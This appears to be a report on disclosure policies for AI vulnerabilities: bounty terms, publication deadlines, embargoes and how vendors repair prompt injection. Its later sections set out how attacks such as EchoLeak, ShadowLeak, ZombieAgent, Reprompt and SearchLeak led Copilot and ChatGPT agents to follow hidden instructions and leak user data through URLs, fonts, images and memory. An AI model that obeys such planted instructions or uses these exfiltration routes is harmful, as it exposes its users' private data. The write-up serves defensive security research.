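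Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks through private programmes. Both companies select the participants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions, in this case about biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which ran from April to June 2026, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five such questions.

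| Programme | Prompt injection in scope? | What the researcher must show | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public programme | Not mentioned | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | No general scale | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Yes, if it takes over a victim's agent | Harmful action or data leak, at least 50% of the time | Up to $7,500 | After OpenAI authorises it |
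| Google, AI programme | Only if it causes a qualifying harm | A result such as stolen data or an unauthorised action | Up to $20,000 or $30,000 (reports differ) | After reasonable notice |
| Microsoft, Copilot programme | Yes, if it affects someone besides the attacker | At least moderate severity, on the latest version | $250 to $30,000 | Outline after the fix, exploit details 30 days later |
| Anthropic, Model Safety programme | No, universal jailbreaks only | Detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's express consent |
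| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 bio bounty | No, universal jailbreaks only | Answers to all five questions from a clean chat | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |

### Who decides when to publish

Google gives researchers the most freedom. Brown and Jaycox write that it pays researchers for the flaws they find, not for keeping quiet about them. They say Google asks for "reasonable notice before any disclosure", and that researchers who want a reward must give it time to fix the flaw.

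Anthropic says in its public programme that "We fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover". But it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists "until you have received written confirmation from us". It sets itself no deadline for giving that confirmation, although it sets deadlines for other vendors when it reports flaws to them. While they wait, researchers may report similar flaws to other companies. This permission would have been useful in the EchoLeak case, where Aim suspected that several vendors had the same weakness.

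OpenAI's safety programme follows the rules of its security bounty, with some additions. In July 2024 those rules required researchers to keep "vulnerability details confidential until authorized for release by OpenAI's security team". The team "aims to provide authorization within 90 days of report receipt". Unlike Project Zero's 90-day deadline, this is a target, and a researcher who has heard nothing after 90 days still needs permission.

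Microsoft's terms, last updated on 20 November 2026, are the strictest of the four on deadlines. Researchers who want a bounty must keep their reports confidential while Microsoft works on them. Once it has fixed the flaw, they may release "high-level descriptions" of their research and "non-reversible demonstrations". For 30 days after the fix, they must withhold exploit code and details that would help attackers. Researchers who set a deadline for the fix at any point "will forfeit" their eligibility for a bounty. Under these terms, Aim would have forfeited any bounty for EchoLeak if it had given Microsoft 90 days to fix the flaw.

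All four companies say these conditions protect customers until a fix is ready. That does not explain why a researcher should wait another 30 days after a server-side fix, which customers do not need to install, so the 30-day rule makes more sense for Windows than for Copilot. The wait after a server-side fix might still help if the fix missed a variant of the attack or if other vendors' products had the same flaw.

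The non-disclosure agreements are much broader. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say that it exists and that they took part, but they need the company's consent to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or details of the safeguards. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Publishing a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons could be dangerous, and one that Anthropic has blocked may still work on another company's model. But the agreements also prevent participants from publishing harmless findings, such as how many attempts they needed or whether a fix worked, unless the company agrees. Outsiders then have to rely on the company's account of how well its safeguards held up.

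### When the vendor rejects a report

A researcher may have to stay silent even about a report the vendor has rejected. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies, applies its disclosure rules to every submission, "including Duplicates, Out of Scope, and Not Applicable submissions". Under its *Standard Disclosure Terms*, "no submissions may be publicly disclosed at any time" unless the company running the programme consents or its own rules allow it. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd for both its security and safety programmes, and in 2024 its security bounty followed these standard terms.

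These terms let a vendor decline to fix a problem and also prevent the person who found it from warning anyone. A vendor that decides a report does not describe a flaw should have little to fear from its publication. If publishing the report would put users at risk, the vendor was probably wrong to dismiss it.

The rule is easier to defend for duplicates, because the vendor may still be fixing the flaw someone else reported first. An out-of-scope report may also describe a real danger in a product the bounty does not cover. The rule is hardest to defend for reports the vendor considers not applicable, since these may never lead to a fix.

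Bugcrowd lets researchers report an out-of-scope flaw directly to the vendor instead of through the platform if they want to keep the right to publish it. But they have to know in advance that the vendor will consider the flaw out of scope. This is often hard to predict with AI products, because the decision may depend on how much harm an injection does or how often it works.

Microsoft requires researchers to keep a report confidential while it addresses the flaw and lets them publish after a fix, but its bounty terms give no publication date for flaws it decides not to fix. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can ask for one re-review within 30 days, and Microsoft's second answer is final. Microsoft can permanently ban a researcher for threatening to publish unless it changes its decision, though it does not count disclosure under its coordinated disclosure policy as a threat.

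### Legal protection for researchers

Testing someone else's product can expose a researcher to legal action. In the United States, the main concerns are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts bypassing technical protections. Many vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules in good faith.

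Microsoft promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms. It also treats research that follows the terms as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That protects researchers more than a promise not to sue, because it bears on whether they broke the law. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action. Both companies reserve the power to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, in Anthropic's case at its "sole determination".

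Many vendors offer no safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not, and the 96 vendors without a reporting channel had no policy that could include one. A vendor also cannot make promises for other companies, and Microsoft warns that these third parties may still sue. This matters for AI agents because an attack on one may pass through a model, an email service and a connector that belong to three different businesses.

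Researchers who study jailbreaks have less certain protection. OpenAI's 2024 rules extended its safe harbour to research on model safety, even though its bounty excluded such research. Anthropic's safe harbour covers research that follows its policy on finding vulnerabilities in its systems, so it is unclear how far jailbreak testers could rely on it. Google's rules on prohibited uses of its AI have an exception for educational and scientific work. Brown and Jaycox say this exception allows security researchers to report flaws through product feedback buttons.

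In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Because this is a policy rather than a law, the department can change it, and it does not stop companies from suing. It was also written for people looking for security flaws, which may not include someone testing whether a model will give dangerous advice.

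For many researchers, the vendor's promise is the most specific protection available, and it usually depends on following the vendor's publication rules. Anthropic, for example, offers its safe harbour to people who follow its policy when both researching and disclosing flaws. Someone who tires of waiting and publishes without permission could lose that protection as well as the bounty.

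## How long researchers should wait before publishing

Keeping a report private gives the vendor time to write a fix that works, but someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime and use it against users who have had no warning. A deadline limits that risk, but if it passes before the vendor has finished, the researcher publishes and attackers can read about a flaw they can still exploit. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic each announced that they would shorten their 90-day windows, because they think AI has made the private period more dangerous.

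### The economics of deadlines

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a public body, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long a flaw stays private, and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. The vendor pays to develop the patch, but its customers bear most of the damage from attacks, so without outside pressure it releases the patch later than would be best for society. A shorter private period leads the vendor to release the patch sooner, because delay costs it more when customers will soon know about the flaw. Schneier's essay makes much the same argument without a mathematical model.

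The shortest waiting period is not necessarily the best. Arora and colleagues point out that the length of the period affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed. Publishing before the patch is ready also exposes users, however much it motivates the vendor. The right length depends on how strongly vendors respond to the threat of publication.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* considers a different harm. In its model, releasing an update reveals the flaw to a hacker, who can then easily attack users who decide that installing the update isn't worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort, because they might well have found the flaw anyway and secrecy would protect few people. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update tells the hacker about a flaw they would probably never have found.

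AI has made searching for security flaws much cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, each of which lets someone with limited access to a computer gain more control of it. The run also confirmed the flaws and wrote patches for them. It cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, which many criminal groups could afford. OpenAI restricts access to its strongest cybersecurity models, so attackers may have to use weaker ones, but only until similar models are widely available.

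### The new deadlines

Since 2021, Project Zero had followed a rule called "90 + 30". Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they did, the team waited another 30 days to publish the details, which gave users time to install the patch. On 13 November 2026 it replaced this rule with a fixed period counted from the day of the report. The period is 90 days, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. From then on, the team will publish the details on day 30 even if the vendor released its patch on day 29.

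The extra 30 days disappeared because attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch and write an exploit almost immediately. Silvanovich considers zero a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of how long this takes. If so, keeping the details private after a patch does little to stop a capable attacker, and it may mislead users into thinking they have a month to install the patch.

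Project Zero is shortening the period before publication because attackers are also more likely to find the same flaws independently. The team also has far more flaws to report. In some products it used to find a few a year and now finds several a week. Under the old policy, its staff often had to write to a vendor several times about one report to agree on whether the flaw was fixed. The new policy counts from the date of the report, so both sides can automate the schedule. Project Zero will still check fixes and tell vendors when a fix falls short, but the result will no longer affect the publication date.

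Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. Some vendors might also decide that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to lower the deadline in steps. The vendors also objected that a strict deadline would make them fix Project Zero's reports before more serious flaws reported by other people. The gradual schedule does not solve this problem, which could get worse at 30 days. Project Zero hopes that vendors will eventually fix everything promptly, which would make the order matter less.

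Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortens the company's wait before publishing flaws it finds in other people's software. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the wait will fall from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. If the person who maintains an open-source project does not answer the first report, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

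Anthropic argues that its old disclosure window assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw. Neither assumption still holds, it says, because models can now help with the fix and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the exceptions, which leave the company much more discretion than Project Zero now allows itself.

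| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous window | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix | 90 days |
| New window | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, from 1 January 2027 |
| Wait for full details after a patch | None beyond the fixed date | Usually 30 days, previously 45 |
| More time for the vendor | Only in rare cases, such as the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws | 14 days if a fix is progressing, longer if the flaw is unusually hard to fix |
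| Flaws that attackers are already using | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

Project Zero will also publish early if the vendor asks it to, and may do so if someone else has already revealed the details. Anthropic exempts flaws that its models have found but no human has reviewed, such as those from a scanning service it offers to open-source projects. It also expects to negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure, where patches can be slow to install, and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing a technical standard that many products follow.

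The two organisations disagree about how much attackers can learn from a patch. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch so that users have time to install it. The wait makes sense if publishing the details would help attackers who could not work them out from the patch. Silvanovich's estimate implies that few of the attackers who matter need those details. Neither organisation gives figures that would settle this, and they could both be right about different software, since some patches are easier to decipher than others.

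Project Zero and Anthropic also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely an attacker is to find it, so it should not change the deadline. Project Zero can apply one deadline to everything partly because it reports only serious flaws. Anthropic gives maintainers more time for less serious flaws and generally accepts their judgment of severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium instead of high gets 15 extra days.

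The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now want low- and medium-severity reports to go straight into the project's public bug tracker. Bressers (2026) explains and endorses this policy in *Dear Open Source Developers*. Under the project's own rules, a minor flaw in curl therefore gets no private period, while Anthropic's default for such a flaw is 45 days. Curl's approach saves its maintainers the work of keeping flaws secret when disclosure would do little harm. Anthropic's longer window lets maintainers work on the most dangerous reports first.

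### How often people find the same flaw

Both organisations rely heavily on rediscovery, but neither gives a rate for it. Anthropic reports only that it is seeing more of it as models improve. The best-documented recent case involves two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find one of them. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both.

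VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reviewed the flaws that Anthropic had made public and found that maintainers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic reported them. In one case, another company, AISLE, had discovered the flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic's report.

These cases show that rediscovery happens, but not how often, because when only one person has found a flaw, no one can tell how long it would have taken someone else to find it. The cases also come only from people who reported what they found. A friendly rediscoverer may get the flaw fixed sooner, as AISLE did, while an attacker has good reason to keep it secret. How often attackers rediscover flaws matters most for setting a deadline, but it is also the hardest to observe.

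No deadline covers the time before a flaw is reported. By VulnCheck's figures, Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of its findings to maintainers at the time of the analysis. Anthropic has people check most findings before sending them, and it tries not to send a project more than its maintainers can handle. Those are good reasons for delay, but a flaw could wait for months at Anthropic before the 30-day disclosure window opens, and other people can find it in the meantime.

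### A worked example

How much a shorter window helps depends on how quickly other people find the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw nobody else has found yet is equally likely to be found on any given day. If *p* is the chance that someone else finds it within 90 days, the chance within *t* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/90). The table uses two invented values of *p*, one for a flaw that is hard to find and one for a flaw that many people with good models might find.

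| Days private | Chance of rediscovery if it is 10% in 90 days | Chance of rediscovery if it is 50% in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 21% |
| 45 | 5% | 29% |
| 60 | 7% | 37% |
| 90 | 10% | 50% |
| 150 | 16% | 69% |

Cutting the wait before publishing from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by about 7 percentage points for the obscure flaw and 29 for the easy one. These figures are based on a constant rate of rediscovery, which is a simplification. Rediscovery probably comes in bursts, because many people try a new model on the same software soon after the model is released.

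The table doesn't show what happens when the vendor misses the deadline. Suppose the fix takes 150 days, the longest EchoLeak's could have taken if Microsoft finished in May. A 90-day deadline would leave the flaw public and unfixed for 60 days, a 60-day deadline for 90 days, and a 30-day deadline for 120 days.

One way to compare the two dangers is to count the days before the fix on which anyone besides the researcher and the vendor knows about the flaw. If the researcher stays quiet for all 150 days, the expected count is about 12 days for the obscure flaw and 61 for the easy one. With a 30-day deadline, it rises to about 121 and 123 days, nearly all of them after publication. So if the vendor would take 150 days regardless of the deadline, the short deadline is much worse.

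The deadline helps only if it speeds up the fix. To break even on this measure, a 30-day deadline must bring the fix forward from day 150 to about day 42 for the obscure flaw, or day 88 for the easy one. Faster rediscovery makes short deadlines easier to justify, as Project Zero and Anthropic argue, but even a 50% chance of rediscovery within 90 days doesn't justify one unless the vendor also works much faster.

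This count treats all days as equally bad, but a day on which everyone knows about a flaw is usually worse than a day on which one other person does, especially if that person is harmless. This strengthens the case for waiting. On the other hand, users can sometimes protect themselves once they know about a flaw, perhaps by switching off the affected feature.

### Deadlines that maintainers cannot meet

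Anthropic's own reports suggest that missed deadlines could be common. On 22 May 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws that the company had reported to open-source projects, 97 of which it knew had patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

Every report Anthropic had made by 22 May was more than 160 days old by then. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, 967 of them would still have had no known patch long after 90 days. The real number of open flaws may be lower, since Anthropic does not hear about every patch and maintainers may have rejected some reports. VulnCheck has also found discrepancies in the dashboard's figures. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large backlog.

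When Anthropic announced the new policy, it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without becoming public, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. This was probably better for users than publishing all the flaws at once. But it also showed maintainers that the deadline can slip, and the deadline puts pressure on them only if they believe it will be enforced.

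The economic argument may not fit these projects well. The vendor in Arora and colleagues' model delays because fixing flaws quickly costs money and other people bear much of the harm. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who delay because they have no time, and the threat of publication does not change that. Anthropic tries to help by sending a suggested patch where it can and by agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports. If its shorter window works, that may be due more to this help than to the deadline.

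### Flaws that affect many organisations

When a flaw affects software as widely used as PHP, many organisations need time to prepare before it becomes public. They usually get it through an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret within a limited group until a set date. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, describes embargoes as a way to protect customers while vendors develop, test and package a fix.

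OpenAI drew on its two months of work on the PHP flaws to propose a procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, and a security company might write filters that block the attack.
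3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, these included the White House and CISA.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early, based on whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. The plan has no fixed deadline, and OpenAI is asking others how long the window should be. The group would reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, if attackers began using it, if a public patch revealed it or if a stalled repair increased the danger to users. This resembles the case-by-case judgment that Project Zero has just abandoned. It may work for a few critical flaws a year, but OpenAI expects such findings to increase sharply.

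Notifying more people before publication helps more of them prepare but makes a leak more likely. If an embargo has 50 members and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the secrecy around PHP lasted from August until October and broke down just before the patches came out. Many websites went offline as a precaution.

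Red Hat still thinks embargoes are worth having. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a human process built on trust. A Spanish article with the same title, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), adds that after a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm it, judge how much harm it could do, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. These steps take time, and all of them are still necessary when the deadline is shorter.

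Open Source Security (2026), Bressers's website, takes the opposite view: "The age of security embargoes is over". It questions how an open-source project with countless users could work out whom to tell, and advises anyone who builds software to plan for critical flaws that arrive without notice. Companies such as Red Hat have a commercial interest in hearing early, but so do their customers. The more practical objection is that an embargo protects only those told in advance, and that group must be small enough to keep the flaw secret.

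### Flaws in hosted AI products

None of these deadlines applies when an outsider finds a flaw in Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic applies its policy to flaws it finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has permission to test. It has a separate policy for reports about its own products. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise covers flaws in other companies' software. Project Zero applies its deadline to Google's products, but only for flaws its own team finds.

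Outside researchers can still set their own deadline, though at Microsoft they would forfeit any bounty by doing so. Some of the recent arguments for a shorter deadline apply better than others to a product like Copilot.

The argument about attackers studying patches mostly does not apply to AI products. When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers, attackers have no patch to download and compare with the old version. They might notice that an attack has stopped working, but usually only if they were already trying it. The argument does apply to products that people install, including the part of a coding agent that runs on a laptop.

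Publication can come weeks after a server-side fix, even though users have nothing to install. AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, let an attacker set up an AI agent inside a victim's organisation through a single link. OpenAI fixed it by 8 June 2026, and The Hacker News reported it on 24 July, 46 days later. The delay may have given the researchers time to check the fix.

Rediscovery is a stronger reason, though the evidence for it comes mainly from ordinary software. An AI model can search the Linux kernel's public source code for as long as someone pays for it. Outsiders cannot read Copilot's code, so they have to test it through the product, where the vendor might notice them. Aim needed about three months to work out an attack. But a prompt injection is written in ordinary language and often resembles published attacks on other products, and an attacker could have an AI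 agent try thousands of variations. Vendors can best estimate the rate of rediscovery, because their duplicate bug reports show how often two people find the same flaw and how far apart in time.

Anthropic's point that models speed up repairs applies only partly to AI products. A model can help rewrite a faulty link filter, but it cannot easily write a patch that stops another model from following instructions in an email. But a vendor that runs its own product can switch off a dangerous feature for everyone on the day of the deadline, which the maintainers of PHP could not do. A missed deadline is therefore less excusable. It may also be more harmful if the vendor does nothing, because no one else can repair the product.

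Project Zero's reason for using a fixed date applies especially well to hosted AI products. Silvanovich notes that it is particularly difficult to agree on whether a flaw is fixed when the code is not public and does not run on users' machines, which is true of most of these products. If publication has to wait for a fix that only the vendor can inspect, the vendor can postpone it by saying that the work is unfinished. A deadline counted from the date of the report avoids that argument, but the researcher still has to decide how much detail to publish if the attack still works on that day.

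Several vendors may share a weakness, as Aim suspected after EchoLeak. Anthropic's policy on flaws in other people's software offers a model for such cases. When a flaw reflects a pattern across many projects, Anthropic aims to tell all the affected maintainers and give them time to respond before publishing. A researcher with an attack on one AI assistant could do the same for other affected vendors while the first is still working on its repair, if the first vendor's terms allow it.

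## What counts as a fix when a model misreads text

When a vendor corrects a flaw in a document viewer's code, the attack stops working for everyone who installs the update. Vendors have no equivalent correction for prompt injection, because models process instructions and data as a single text. They can change the software around the model or make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, and they may call either a fix.

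### Kinds of repair

An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Rehberger reported in October 2025 shows how the options differ. On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger describes a victim who opens a shared Word document and types "hi there" to Copilot. Instructions in the document make Copilot search the victim's mailbox for an email about a code. Copilot then writes a small web page that loads a font from the attacker's server, with the text of the email in the font's address. When Copilot previews the page, the victim's computer requests the font, and the attacker reads the email in the request.

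Microsoft could have blocked the wording of that document, but the attacker could have rephrased it to get past the filter. Blocking a known prompt stops people who copy it but doesn't fix the weakness. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) points out that filters work better against attacks on databases, because those attacks have to follow the rules of a programming language. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

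Retraining a filter or the model can also stop attacks whose wording nobody has reported yet. But it only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and nobody can list the wordings that still work.

Closing the route by which data leaves has a more definite result. If Copilot's preview could not load anything from outside servers, no wording in the document could make it leak an email by loading a font. The document could still make Copilot search the mailbox or give the victim a false answer, and the attacker could look for another way to get data out. But this attack would no longer work, and the researcher could confirm that by trying to load a font. Rehberger considers external communication the only part of the system where a vendor can realistically enforce a limit.

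A vendor can also require the user's approval before the assistant acts. This works only if the approval comes from the user. Copilot normally displayed a web page's code until the user switched to the preview, but Rehberger's document could tell Copilot to show the preview. Users also have to understand what they are approving. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT, the agent sent private details, in an encoding most people cannot read, to what looked like a company's HR service. Many users would probably have approved that request.

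The most thorough repair is to remove the agent's access to data or tools. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do nothing the stranger couldn't. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak whatever the email said. But it would also prevent an assistant from checking a company's order records to answer a customer's email, which is the kind of work people want it for.

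### Copilot after EchoLeak

Varonis, a data security company, published three more attacks on Copilot products in 2026. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes one on Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, and says that Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website with a prompt in the URL, and Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it.

Copilot had a safeguard that kept private data out of its web requests, but it covered only the first request. When Varonis asked Copilot to fetch the same address twice, with a secret phrase in it, Copilot removed the phrase the first time and sent it the second. The attack prompt therefore included an instruction to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, so the original link did not show what data the attacker would ask for. The Next Web dates the report to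 August 2025 and the patch to January 2026. Varonis confirms the patch but does not say which part of the attack it blocks.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search that again used a link with a prompt in its address, but extracted data in a new way. Microsoft converted Copilot's answers to plain text to stop images in them from loading, but only once the answers were complete. While an answer was still appearing, the browser had time to request an image from it. The image's address belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which Copilot's content security policy allowed. Bing then contacted the attacker's server to fetch the picture, and passed on the stolen data in the address.

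SearchLeak needed all three flaws, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them, but the other two would have remained available for a different attack. The Bing route closely resembles EchoLeak's route through Teams, since both used a trusted Microsoft service that would contact an outside server on request. Removing Teams from the list of trusted domains would have closed that route but not routes through other services that behaved the same way.

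Rehberger's font attack, CVE-2026-24299, got past the same policy through a different gap. Copilot's preview already removed ordinary image tags, so Rehberger asked Copilot for other ways to load something from outside, and it suggested background images and then fonts. The list of trusted domains varied between Word, Excel and other places Copilot ran, and the rules for fonts were looser than those for images. After EchoLeak, two more attacks got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through gaps in a defence that had already failed once.

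Microsoft fixed the flaws Rehberger found at different times and probably by different means. Rehberger had also planted instructions in Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. These instructions made Copilot send out any password the user mentioned in later chats. Microsoft reported this attack fixed on 6 December 2025. Rehberger thinks the fix was more training and filtering, so it probably made the attack less likely to work. Microsoft did not close the font route, which had let data out, until 5 March 2026.

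Varonis' third attack, *CoSnitch* (2026), again used a prompt in a link to Copilot Personal. The researchers asked Copilot why such a prompt could not run automatically. Its explanation included an undocumented setting that was supposedly disabled, and when they added the setting to a link, the prompt ran. Varonis reported this in December 2025, before the Reprompt patch, so CoSnitch doesn't show that the patch failed. But Microsoft didn't release a fix for CoSnitch until 18 August 2026, about seven months after it patched Reprompt.

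Some of these repeated findings are not evidence that prompt injection is unsolvable. When a link submits a prompt, the application presents the attacker's text as the user's own request, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Microsoft can prevent this with ordinary code that requires the user to press Enter. Attacks are harder to prevent when they are in a document or email that the assistant has to read to do its job.

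### ChatGPT and the fix for ShadowLeak

ChatGPT had the same problem with links. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI said on 30 April 2025 that a fix had reached all users, 15 days after the security company reported the flaw. On 6 May, Tenable found that the attack still worked. OpenAI asked for ideas on how to fix it, and on 11 July it announced further repairs, including a check on where a visitor had come from before a prompt could be submitted automatically.

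ShadowLeak was an indirect injection against Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search a user's email and the web. Radware, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, describes the attack in *ShadowLeak*. An email carried hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address and add them to a URL. The agent refused simple versions of the request. The researchers then claimed it had full authorisation, told it to keep trying if a request failed, and asked it to encode the details, supposedly to protect them. This version worked every time in their tests. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen the theft on its own network.

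OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025 by stopping ChatGPT from changing web addresses. The agent could still open an address from an email but could not add private data to that address. This blocked the method in Radware's report regardless of the email's contents.

On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a way around the fix. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the attacker could write the addresses in advance, one for each letter and digit. To send the name "Zoe", the agent would open the addresses for Z, O and E, and the attacker's server would record the visits. To keep the characters in order, Radware used a separate set of 36 addresses for each position, or 360 for a ten-character message, plus a few for spaces.

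ChatGPT followed the new rule throughout this attack by opening every address exactly as written, but choosing which address to open also sends information. ZombieAgent therefore relied on the same main weakness as ShadowLeak, that a stranger's email could make the agent contact a stranger's server.

ZombieAgent also got around a limit on access. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after using a connector, the feature that links it to services such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. Radware used a shared file to store an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, so that it would read the attacker's email before answering each message.

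OpenAI fixed these problems on 16 December. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that ChatGPT now generally refuses to open links from emails unless they are well known and public. This fix is broader because an attacker's newly made list of addresses would not be well known. Rehberger says that checking addresses against a search engine's index, as Google and OpenAI do, limits large-scale theft but can still leak small amounts of data.

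| Finding | Product | Reported | Fixed | Way in | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | Email | Image request through Teams |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Email | Data added to a web address |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | Prompt in a link | Repeated web requests |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Email or file | Choice of prepared addresses |
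| CVE-2026-24299 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | Shared document | Font request |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Prompt in a link | Data added to a web address |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not given | By 15 June 2026 | Prompt in a link | Image request through Bing |

### How often injections still succeed

AI companies now publish measurements of how well their models resist prompt injection, usually in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. The best recent results are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, a security firm, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

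According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August 2026 figures show that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect attacks, the type used in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
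| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
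| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 2.94% |

According to VentureBeat's figures, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but a persistent attacker usually succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. A single rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to the security of a product built on it. The tests also differ too much to use the table to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's.

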